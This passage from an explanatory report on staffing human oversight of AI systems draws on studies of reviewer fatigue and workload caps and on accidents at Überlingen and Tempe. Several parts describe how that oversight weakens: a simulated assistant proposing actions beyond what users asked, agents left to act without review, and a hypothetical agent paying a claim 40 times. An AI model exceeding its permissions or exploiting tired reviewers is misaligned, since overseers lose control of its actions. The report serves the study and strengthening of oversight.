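Two of the agents were almost equally accurate on their own. One built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 72.8 per cent of the first half correctly, and one built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5 per cent. But for a target of 76 per cent, the GPT-5.4 agent needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases and the Sonnet 5 agent only 29.6 per cent. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more reliably. The published results imply that about 84 per cent of the Sonnet 5 answers accepted without review were correct, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.4.

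The difference would affect staffing considerably, even though accuracy alone would give no reason to prefer either agent. If the insurer had to review 39.2 per cent of its 200 decisions an hour at six minutes each, it would need 12 people on duty to keep utilisation at or below 70 per cent. At 29.6 per cent, it would need nine.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the general point, because no clinicians reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90 per cent of the reviewed cases would end up correct, then calculated how far this could fall before an agent missed the target. The limit was about 68 per cent for Sonnet 5 and 81 per cent for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 needs better reviewers as well as more of them. Comparisons at a single target can also mislead, because some agents use only a few confidence levels, which makes their review share change in large steps. Two other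 agents were equally accurate, but the one with the more informative confidence levels needed 61.9 per cent of its cases reviewed, while the other needed 33.9 per cent.

The target of 76 per cent is also low, as it permits almost one wrong answer in four, which few organisations would accept for decisions about people. At a target of 85 per cent, every agent needed review of more than 90 per cent of cases. No review threshold could have raised any agent's success rate above 90 per cent, because that was the assumed success rate of the reviewers. Selective review therefore saves little on this task when the required reliability is close to that of the reviewers.

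A low review share can also result from too little evidence. An agent built on the model GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9 per cent of cases to review and reached an estimated 76.2 per cent on the second half, just above the target. It failed because the lower end of its interval, 72.5 per cent, was below the target. An organisation that looked only at the estimate would have hired far too few reviewers.

### How the inputs change after launch

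A pilot tests one version of a system on one mix of cases. Chatrath and colleagues recommend repeating the whole procedure after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kinds of cases it receives. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the organisation can recalculate from the existing records. Suppliers update AI models often, sometimes several times a year, so the staffing calculation needs a date and a model version.

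The software company that He and colleagues studied is the best-documented case of how these inputs change when output grows quickly. The 564 of its 802 developers who were active in at least three months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Reviews may also have become longer, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

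The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell to make up the difference. He and his colleagues found that it dropped from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Together, these figures imply that the total number of reviews with human comments grew by roughly two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that a reviewer's capacity for detailed review hardly changed. To keep commenting on 39 per cent of the larger volume, the company would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had.

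Turnaround times for all pull requests made the review backlog look solved when it was not. Among pull requests with a commented review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the increase, 114 at the peak and still about 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, the time that marked the slowest tenth peaked at around 66 hours and then improved, because more of them skipped detailed review. The company did not assign AI tools to developers at random, so the exact size of AI's effect is uncertain.

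Evidence from open-source software points in the same direction but is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80 per cent of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by another person, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific people rather than a general habit of checking AI-written code less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. Open-source volunteers have no employer who decides how many reviewers to hire, so neither result shows how a staffed team would behave.

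Naito calculates how long a team's spare capacity lasts when the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and the number of reviewers stays the same. The team reaches capacity in ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where s is current capacity divided by current workload and g is the annual growth rate. At 30 per cent growth a year, doubling the team adds only 2.6 years. Naito wrote this for patent offices, courts and journals, which cannot control how much people send them, and the growth rates are assumptions. An insurer with a stable number of customers may see no such growth.

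If the insurer's cases grew by 30 per cent a year, its two reviewers would reach 85 per cent utilisation after about nine months and 100 per cent after 16. By the ninth month, the average wait would have risen from six minutes to 16. To have a third reviewer ready by then, assuming recruitment and training take six months, the insurer would have to start recruiting about three months after launch, when utilisation is still 75 per cent and the queue looks manageable.

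## Setting a limit on how much one person reviews

The staffing formulas assume that a reviewer is as careful with the sixtieth case of the day as with the first. If she is not, a team can clear its queue and still miss errors, so an organisation also needs a limit on how much each person reviews.

### How overload leads to missed errors

A reviewer who falls behind usually spends less time on each case. The insurer's reviewer still reads the claim and the system's recommendation, but she may stop phoning the claimant or opening the original invoice. These independent checks are slow, and the log doesn't show whether she made them. Without them she can only judge whether the system's answer is plausible, which makes automation bias more likely.

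A reviewer's attention also declines during the day. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter after that, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

The resulting errors are hard to see in an organisation's own records. Naito shows why with a short calculation. If V cases arrive, a share p contain an error, and reviewers detect a share d of those errors, the organisation sees V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). Suppose the insurer's reviewers get 100 cases containing ten errors and catch nine. If the volume then doubles and their detection rate halves from 90 to 45 per cent, they still catch nine errors. A manager who counts corrected errors would notice no change, although the reviewers now miss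 11 errors instead of one.

### Errors that reviewers stop expecting

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they have plenty of time. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did.

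*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in medical images. It reanalyses an experiment in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51 per cent of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority verdict of seven students did not help, because most students got these cells wrong.

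The same researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Users got immediate feedback on their answers for a third of the images. Of the remaining images, 20 per cent showed cancerous cells. The researchers randomly divided users into groups that saw different proportions of cancerous cells in the feedback images. In the group where that proportion was also 20 per cent, individual users missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10 to 15 per cent of the healthy ones. Users in the group where it was 50 per cent missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

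Users could take as long as they wanted on each image, so a limit on caseload would probably not have prevented most of these misses. An organisation whose AI system is nearly always right may need to show its reviewers more examples of errors as well as give them fewer cases. It is uncertain how much this would help, because a person can judge a cell at a glance, while a caseworker reviewing a benefit refusal has to read a file and apply rules.

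### Experiments on workload

The closest randomised experiment on workload comes from hospitals. Technicians and nurses often watch the heart rhythms of many patients on screens in a separate room, much as a supervisor might watch several AI agents. Segall, Hobbs and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry*, noted that there were no guidelines on how many patients one person could safely watch. They randomly assigned 42 technicians and nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients each in a four-hour simulation. The participants also had to document events and make phone calls, as they would at work.

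During the session, a simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills within minutes without treatment. Participants with more patients took longer to report it. Those watching 48 patients also failed to respond within 20 seconds more often than any other group. The researchers assigned the workloads at random, so workload probably caused the delays, rather than differences between the participants.

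The 42 people were in five groups of only eight or nine, which is too few to find a precise safe limit. The number of patients one person can monitor also can't be converted into a number of AI agents. Heart monitors display a few standard signals and sound alarms, while an agent produces text and actions that take longer to interpret. If anything, one person can probably watch fewer agents than heart monitors.

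A later study by Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) used simulated heart rhythm disturbances in working hospital units. Responses slowed as the nurses' perceived workload rose, and more experienced staff were no faster. The researchers had limited ability to separate workload from other conditions on the units, so the study is weaker evidence than the laboratory trial. Still, it suggests that an organisation should test experienced reviewers before giving them a higher limit.

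### Hospital studies of workload and deaths

Much larger studies compare patients whose carers had different workloads. They measure real harm, but nobody assigned the workloads at random, so busier wards or operating theatres may differ from quieter ones in other ways.

In many US hospitals, one anaesthetist supervises several operations at once while a nurse anaesthetist or trainee stays with each patient. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) covers 578,815 patients who had major surgery at 23 hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The study matched similar patients and adjusted for differences in risk. When the anaesthetist covered up to two overlapping operations, 5.06 per cent of patients died or had a serious complication. The rate was 5.25 per cent with two to three operations and 5.75 per cent with three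 to four.

The highest rate is 14 per cent above the lowest, or about one additional patient harmed for every 145 operations. An increase of that size would be minor for a team reviewing expense claims but serious for one reviewing medical decisions. The arrangement resembles AI oversight in that one expert divides her attention among several processes that mostly run without her. But each patient also had another trained person in the room, and an AI agent rarely has an equivalent.

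Studies of nurses have had similar results. In a 2002 paper, Aiken and colleagues compared about 232,000 surgical patients at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with an increase of about 7 per cent in a patient's odds of dying within 30 days of admission.

The English study *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality* shows how much such estimates depend on what researchers adjust for. Among 31 hospital trusts, those with six or fewer patients per nurse on medical wards had 20 per cent lower mortality than those with ten or more. After adjustment for other differences, including the number of doctors, the gap shrank to 11 per cent. The adjusted gap on surgical wards was also 11 per cent, but the interval included no effect. In *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*, Rubbo, Saville and colleagues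 (2023) warn that studies of a single profession may overestimate its effect, because hospitals with more staff in one profession tend to have more in the others too.

A legal limit gives somewhat stronger evidence because it imposes the change in workload on hospitals. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland required many public hospitals to have, on average, at least one nurse for every four patients by day and every seven at night. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared 27 hospitals covered by the law with 28 that were not. The odds of death within 30 days fell by about 11 per cent in the covered hospitals and did not change significantly in the others. The government chose which hospitals to cover, so the groups may have differed, but comparing how each group changed over time removes the effect of any differences that stayed constant.

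Nurses wash, medicate and comfort patients as well as watch for signs of trouble, and a lighter workload could save lives through any of these tasks. The hospital studies therefore support having some limit, but none of them can show how many AI decisions one person should review.

### The cap on cervical smear slides

US law sets a limit for a job that is closer to reviewing AI outputs. Screeners in medical laboratories examine cervical smears under a microscope, most of which are normal, to find the few with signs of cancer. After newspapers reported in 1987 that overworked screeners were missing cancers, Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. Regulations under the law allow a screener to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours.

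The screener must take at least eight hours over the 100 slides, so a laboratory cannot fit them into a morning. For shorter periods, the maximum is the number of hours multiplied by 100 and divided by eight. A screener who spends only four hours of the day on slides can therefore examine no more than 50. At the maximum rate, each slide gets an average of 4.8 minutes.

The limit applies to a screener's total across all her workplaces. If she examines 60 slides at one laboratory in the morning, she can examine at most 40 at another that evening, and each employer has to keep records of her slides and hours. The same rule would help Osei, the council analyst who reviews five AI systems, because reviews of all five would count towards one limit.

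The regulations also state that 100 slides is an absolute maximum, which laboratories must not use as a performance target. Each screener has an individual limit, which may be much lower. A technical supervisor sets it from the screener's results, partly by having someone re-examine a sample of the slides the screener judged normal. The supervisor must reassess the limit at least every six months.

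Some imaging software selects the parts of a slide that a screener should look at, which complicates the counting. Under federal guidance from 2010, a slide counts as half if she examines only those parts, as one if she examines the whole slide without the software's selection, and as one and a half if she does both. Starting with the AI's suggestions and then examining the whole slide therefore uses more of the limit than a full examination alone, so AI assistance may not always save reviewers time.

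The limit of 100 is a regulatory judgment about slides, so copying it for insurance claims or software changes would be arbitrary. An AI review team can more reasonably copy the design, with an individual limit, a minimum duration and regular reassessment.

### A model of reviewer fatigue

If a reviewer's attention is limited, sending them more AI actions might let more dangerous ones through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation of a coding agent that asks permission before acting. Software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and a person reviews the rest.

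The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, C. After that, her reliability falls with each further review:

> r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has reviewed so far, and r is the probability that she catches a dangerous one. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action up to the twenty-fifth action reviewed. After that, r falls to 50 per cent by the fiftieth and 20 per cent by the sixty-fifth, then stays there.

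Turan applied this to 125 proposed actions, chosen to include many ambiguous or disguised ones. Of these, 83 counted as dangerous, meaning they needed a person's approval or should never run. Turan simulated different thresholds and recorded how many dangerous actions got through, either because the software let them run or because the tired reviewer approved them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
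|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, reviewing all of the actions is worse than reviewing some of them. The software lets dangerous actions run when too few are reviewed, but reviewing too many harmless actions uses up the attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones.

This result depends on the software sorting actions better than chance. If it picked actions for review at random, reviewing everything would be best, because each additional review would still have at least a 20 per cent chance of catching a dangerous action, while an unreviewed dangerous action would always get through. An organisation should therefore test its risk scores before using this model to justify reviewing less.

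A strict cap on reviews is much safer when the remaining cases wait than when they go ahead. In the model, anything a reviewer doesn't review runs automatically, so it is safest for a reviewer with a capacity of ten to review 64 per cent of actions, or 80, rather than stop at ten. If unreviewed actions waited until the next day instead, she could stop at ten without letting anything dangerous through.

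Turan assumed the fatigue curve's starting reliability, rate of decline and floor of 20 per cent instead of fitting them to data from real reviewers, and describes the result as a reason to run a human study. The equation also has no term for recovery, so the simulated reviewer stays tired however long she rests, and it cannot show how long a break should be. Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from earlier research and applied it to actions by AI agents. The percentages are best treated as illustrations, because the curve is assumed and one person labelled all the actions.

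### Recent studies of people reviewing AI

Several human studies from 2026 test parts of this model and cast doubt on its assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often did not make the one check that would have revealed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success in finding defects varied considerably. A reviewer's own sense of whether she is coping is therefore a poor basis for setting her limit.

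*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of volume. In this experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on all 18. A second group decided on ten, including all seven unwanted ones, after an AI model had approved the other eight. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four types of action, such as spending money.

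| How the group gave permission | Average number of requests | Unwanted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| AI model approved some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The groups with fewer requests did not block more actions. The group with rules chose "ask" for 81 per cent of its rules, so most decisions still came back to its members. They approved 67 per cent of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided on everything. Yan did not assign everyone in the third group at random, so part of the difference may come from who was in it.

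This shows that fewer requests do not automatically make people more careful. It does not refute the idea of a capacity, because 18 decisions in about 11 minutes would tire few people.

Reviewers' behaviour changes over longer periods of review, but the causes are less certain. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a reviewer who checked 60 AI-made video adverts without help from AI models that flag possible faults. Her median time per advert fell from 4.4 minutes for the first 20 to 1.9 for the next 20 and 1.5 for the last 20. The share of scenes in which she marked the product as wrong fell from 25 to 21 and then 12 per cent. When she reviewed the same adverts with the models' findings, she marked the product as wrong in 61, 50 and 59 per cent of scenes in the same three groups, so the later adverts probably didn't contain fewer faults.

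The apparent fatigue curve comes from one person in an exploratory analysis. She had reviewed adverts from this set before, which may have made her faster or more bored. Nobody had established which marks were correct, so the higher numbers with AI help could include faults she accepted only because the software suggested them.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests in public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Between the first and last tenths, written comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

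Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this better than justified trust, because people who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But if the agents' code improved, reviewers would have had less to comment on even if they read every line. The median time before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog but doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. The study didn't measure the code's quality, so we can't tell from it whether review got worse or the code got better.

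Some people stop reviewing altogether when requests become too frequent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. Some of these users accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. A model in which reliability never falls below 20 per cent does not account for people who stop reviewing.

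To test the fatigue curve directly, researchers would randomly assign people to review different numbers of real cases over a working day and measure how many known errors they caught. An organisation can run a small version of this test on its own team.

### Setting a cap from local data

The first step is to find out how long a careful review takes. The insurer could time an experienced reviewer as she judges a varied sample of claims with no queue waiting. If she averages six minutes per claim and has 6.4 productive hours a day, she could complete at most 64 claims a day, and the cap should be lower than that.

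The insurer would then compare workloads by having its two reviewers handle, for example, 30, 45 or 60 claims a day. It would choose each day's number at random, because naturally busy days may also bring unusual claims. A trained colleague would take the remaining claims on lighter days. The insurer would also place two known errors among each reviewer's daily claims without saying where they are (a *seeded test*), and correct any the reviewer misses.

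To distinguish a catch rate of 90 per cent from one of 70 per cent with reasonable confidence, the insurer needs about 60 known errors at each workload. Two reviewers with two errors a day would reach that in 15 working days, or nine weeks for all three workloads. The results might look like this:

| Claims per reviewer per day | Known errors caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54 of 60 | 90% |
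| 45 | 53 of 60 | 88% |
| 60 | 42 of 60 | 70% |

Here the insurer would set the cap at 45 claims a day, which take four and a half hours to review, or 70 per cent of the productive day. The insurer receives 112 claims a day, so it would need three reviewers on duty instead of two. If the catch rate were low at every workload, a cap would not solve the problem, and the insurer would need to look for the cause in training, the information on the screen or the rarity of errors.

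A sole reviewer produces too little data for such a fine comparison. If she catches 18 of 20 known errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent. Her employer should start with a cautious cap, raise it only after several months of good results, and lower it sooner if she misses serious errors.

To make the cap work in practice, the insurer can borrow the minimum duration from the smear regulations and require reviewers to spread 45 claims over at least four and a half hours. Long cases should count for more, so that a 33-minute claim counts as five or six ordinary ones. Reviews for other AI systems should count towards the same limit, and managers should not reward anyone for reaching it.

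The insurer can also use the data to time breaks by grouping the known errors by how long the reviewer had worked since her last break. If she catches fewer after 90 minutes, breaks should come before then. Tiredness also builds up over the day, so the insurer should vary the break times to separate the two effects. Someone who watches a live system with little happening may need relief much sooner, given how quickly Mackworth's volunteers began to miss signals.

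Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes oversight among several people. They also suggest that a missed seeded error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They give reasons for these proposals but did not test them, and they do not specify how long a session should last. A single miss can be bad luck, so it is a better reason for a short break than for judging the reviewer's performance.

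Rotation gives little rest if a reviewer moves from one queue of AI recommendations to another. Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between doing a task with AI and doing it without, which would also preserve the skill reviewers need. At the insurer, a reviewer could spend the morning checking the system's decisions and the afternoon settling claims herself. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotation, so that no one person reviews too large a share of an agent's work. They recommend a second look at long runs of approvals as well.

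The insurer should repeat the test at least every six months and, as with the staffing calculation, after any substantial change to the AI system. It must also decide in advance what happens to the forty-sixth claim. If the software approves it automatically, the cap limits the reviewer's workload, but the claimant gets no human review.

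## What accidents show about leaving one person on duty

A reviewer who stays within her cap can still miss something, and if she is alone on duty, nobody else is there to catch it. Official accident investigations give the most detailed accounts of how this happens. Investigators reconstruct what the person was doing, often second by second, and say what they think caused the accident. Most of the cases come from aviation and shipping, but one involves a person overseeing an AI system, a self-driving car.

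### The mid-air collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A control centre in Zurich was directing both planes. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes the controllers' shift in detail.

Two controllers were on the roster that night. At about 23:15 local time, when traffic had thinned, one of them went to rest in a lounge beyond calling distance. He would normally have come back early in the morning. His colleague then had to talk to the pilots and also plan the traffic, which meant comparing flight plans with the radar picture to find conflicts early. He also had some of the supervisor's and the system manager's duties, because their shifts had ended at about 23:00. An assistant stayed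 with him, but she was not qualified to control aircraft.

Technicians were working on the centre's computers at the same time. They switched the radar to a backup mode, which turned off the visual warning that two aircraft were about to come too close. The controller did not know the warning was off. The technicians also disconnected the direct phone lines to neighbouring control centres, and the backup phone system had a fault.

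Then a delayed passenger plane approached nearby Friedrichshafen airport. The controller handled it from the next workstation, which had its own radio frequency and a radar screen set to a different scale. He spent several minutes on this plane, partly because he kept trying to phone the airport. Meanwhile the other two planes were converging at the same height.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
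| 23:30:11 | The passenger jet's crew reports its height to Zurich. The cargo plane reached the same height 21 seconds earlier, and the two are about 64 nautical miles apart. |
| 23:33:24 | A warning appears at the control centre in Karlsruhe, whose controllers then try 11 times to phone Zurich. |
| 23:33:49 | This is the last moment at which an order to descend would keep the planes the required distance apart. |
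| 23:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the passenger jet to descend. |
| 23:34:56 | Collision-avoidance devices on board tell the passenger jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend. |
| 23:35:32 | The planes collide while both are descending. |

The passenger jet's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their device. Once the controller saw the passenger jet descending, he thought the problem was solved and turned back to the Friedrichshafen flight. He did not hear the cargo crew report that they were descending too.

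Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, indicated that the planes would have passed safely if both crews had followed their devices' instructions. The BFU also concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if the devices had not reacted. A late human intervention can therefore defeat a working automatic safeguard. If an AI system has such safeguards, its reviewers need to know in advance whether the safeguards or their own decisions take priority.

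### How much the investigators blamed solo duty

The BFU names two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the passenger jet's crew flew contrary to the instruction from their onboard collision-avoidance device. The BFU lists solo duty among the systemic causes. Managers had tolerated it at night for years and had not made sure that every open workstation had a controller. Contradictory international rules on collision-avoidance devices were another systemic cause.

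The investigators judged that the controller could generally have handled the three aircraft safely alone, and that the radar's backup mode was good enough for safe operation. Staffing based on the number of cases would therefore have put one person on this shift. But the centre's manual required a controller guiding an approach to give it unrestricted attention, so the work needed two people as soon as the Friedrichshafen flight appeared.

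The controller did not call his colleague back. The BFU finds this understandable, because he had not seen the conflict and believed he could cope. By the time he realised how serious the phone problem was, it was too late. The BFU also thought he would have been somewhat reluctant to disturb a resting colleague. Normally the supervisor would have decided whether the workstations needed another controller, but after 23:00 the controller had to decide this himself. A sole reviewer has the same difficulty if only she can decide that she needs help.

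Several other people were in the room, including a second system manager and a technical expert whom the centre had assigned to support the controllers during the maintenance. The controller thought the expert was another technician and did not know the system manager was there. The assistants said they avoided judging how controllers worked, because some controllers saw this as overstepping. A colleague at the next desk can serve as a second reviewer only if she is qualified to judge the cases, has the task of doing so and feels free to speak up.

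The centre had received warnings. In May 2001 the same controller had let two aircraft come too close while working alone. Swiss investigators partly blamed his misjudgement and noted that he had no second controller to back him up. The company responded by adding a distance scale to the radar screens. After two near misses, Swiss authorities had also raised concerns about controllers working alone during the day, and the centre had replied that the practice was common internationally. An independent audit in December 2000, however, had found no critical safety problems.

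The night roster once had three controllers, so two could work while the third rested. The centre cut it to two because of a staff shortage, but the long breaks continued. Solo working was normal on quiet nights, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case history from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. In 2007 a court convicted the leader of the maintenance project and three managers at Skyguide, the company that ran the centre. It acquitted four other defendants, partly because solo working was common practice in light traffic.

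The BFU recommended that at least two controllers be on active duty at all times, with one more for approaches to the regional airports unless another unit took these over. It also asked for additional controllers to cover breaks. Without them, one of two rostered controllers works alone whenever the other rests.

Überlingen is a limited comparison for AI review because aircraft keep moving while a controller thinks, whereas an insurance claim can usually wait. The accident is most relevant to people who watch AI agents act in real time, particularly if the agents' actions are hard to reverse.

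### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was following a fixed route, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated both the crash and Uber's staffing decisions, and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

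Uber had originally put two people in each car, one behind the wheel and one in the passenger seat who recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber removed the second operator and had the person behind the wheel do the recording. The company said a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that the cut came less than five months before the crash and that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

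On the night of the crash, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it approached Herzberg at 45 miles per hour. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and did not predict her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator to step in.

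The operator was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked down about six seconds before the car hit Herzberg, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. She told investigators that her attention had been on the tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. Her view of the road was clear, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

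The car, a Volvo, also had factory-fitted emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably represents the best case.

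### Weak monitoring of the operators

The phone use in the crash was part of a wider problem at Uber, which prohibited operators from using phones while driving. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who checked videos from cameras inside the cars identified 18 operators using phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The managers checked infrequently, usually after a report of a possible violation, so they may have missed other cases.

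The NTSB attributes the operator's distraction to "automation complacency", a tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched a video of her at work before the crash.

Uber also encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules. After Uber removed the second operator, there was usually no colleague in the car to see a violation. The cut therefore removed an informal check on the remaining operator's attention, as well as a second person watching the road. Managers could have partly compensated by watching more of the videos, but they rarely watched them.

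The NTSB's formal statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to monitor the car. It then lists as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The statement does not mention the removal of the second operator. In its more detailed findings, the NTSB concludes that this removal increased the demands on the remaining person, reduced redundancy and made the poor oversight more harmful.

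Uber stopped its road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person behind the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two hours. Previously, operators could drive for up to ten hours, as long as they took a break after at most four and a half hours.

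Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, improved the software's predictions and restricted tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. Because it made all these changes together, no one could tell from a better safety record afterwards how much the second person contributed. The NTSB said only that adding the second operator and the attention monitoring "begins to address" the weaknesses in oversight.

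Of these accidents, the Tempe crash is the closest to human oversight of AI, since the operator's main task was to watch an automated system and intervene when necessary. Its lessons apply best to people who supervise AI agents live. A caseworker who approves benefit decisions one at a time has to act on each case, so if she stops paying attention, she approves cases without reading them.

### Combined roles at Reagan National Airport

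A person can also take on too many roles when others are present. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter collided with a passenger jet approaching Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. One controller was handling both the helicopters and the planes using the airport, although other staff were on duty in the tower and it could have split the work between two positions.

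The US safety board adopted its findings in January 2026 and listed the design of the airspace first. The aviation regulator had placed a helicopter route close to the path of landing planes and failed to act on evidence of the danger. The board also criticised relying heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other, and found that the helicopter crew had not done this effectively.

The board listed staffing later among the causes. It found that the high workload of the combined positions contributed to the tower team losing track of the situation and not adequately warning the two crews. Dividing the positions might have produced a better warning, but it would not have moved the helicopter route. Similarly, adding a reviewer does not fix an AI system whose permissions allow it to do too much damage.

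The collision is also a reason to count the roles each person fills as well as the people on duty. If one of three reviewers on duty receives the alerts from two AI systems, many alerts from both in the same hour can overload her while her colleagues have time to spare.

### Tired officers alone on the bridge

Each of these investigations examines one event, but the *Bridge Watchkeeping Safety Study* (2004), by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, reviewed 66 collisions, near collisions, groundings and similar accidents involving merchant ships between 1994 and 2003. A third of the groundings involved a tired officer who was alone on the bridge at night.

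The study linked this tiredness to ships with only two officers to keep watch, the master and the chief officer. If two people alternate around the clock, each stands watch for 84 hours a week, on top of any other work. Two reviewers who evenly split continuous coverage of an AI system would have the same hours.

A night watch is like monitoring a reliable AI system because both involve long periods in which almost nothing happens. But the one-third figure covers officers who were both tired and alone, so we cannot tell from it how much each condition contributed, or whether a rested officer would have managed alone. The branch also chose which accidents to investigate, and may have favoured serious or instructive ones.

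### How quiet shifts become dangerous

In Zurich and Tempe, managers gave one person the work of two and considered this manageable because most shifts were uneventful. Safety then depended on safeguards that person didn't control, such as a conflict warning or emergency braking. When these were switched off, an accident could happen if the person on duty turned their attention elsewhere for a few minutes or seconds, and nobody who could intervene was watching them.

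The same could happen at the insurer. Suppose it leaves one reviewer on duty at night to monitor an AI agent that pays urgent claims. After ten o'clock she also answers the phone and acts as duty manager. One night, technicians doing maintenance turn off the alert for repeated payments without telling her. A customer rings about a burst pipe, and while the reviewer spends 15 minutes finding a plumber, the agent pays another claim 40 times.

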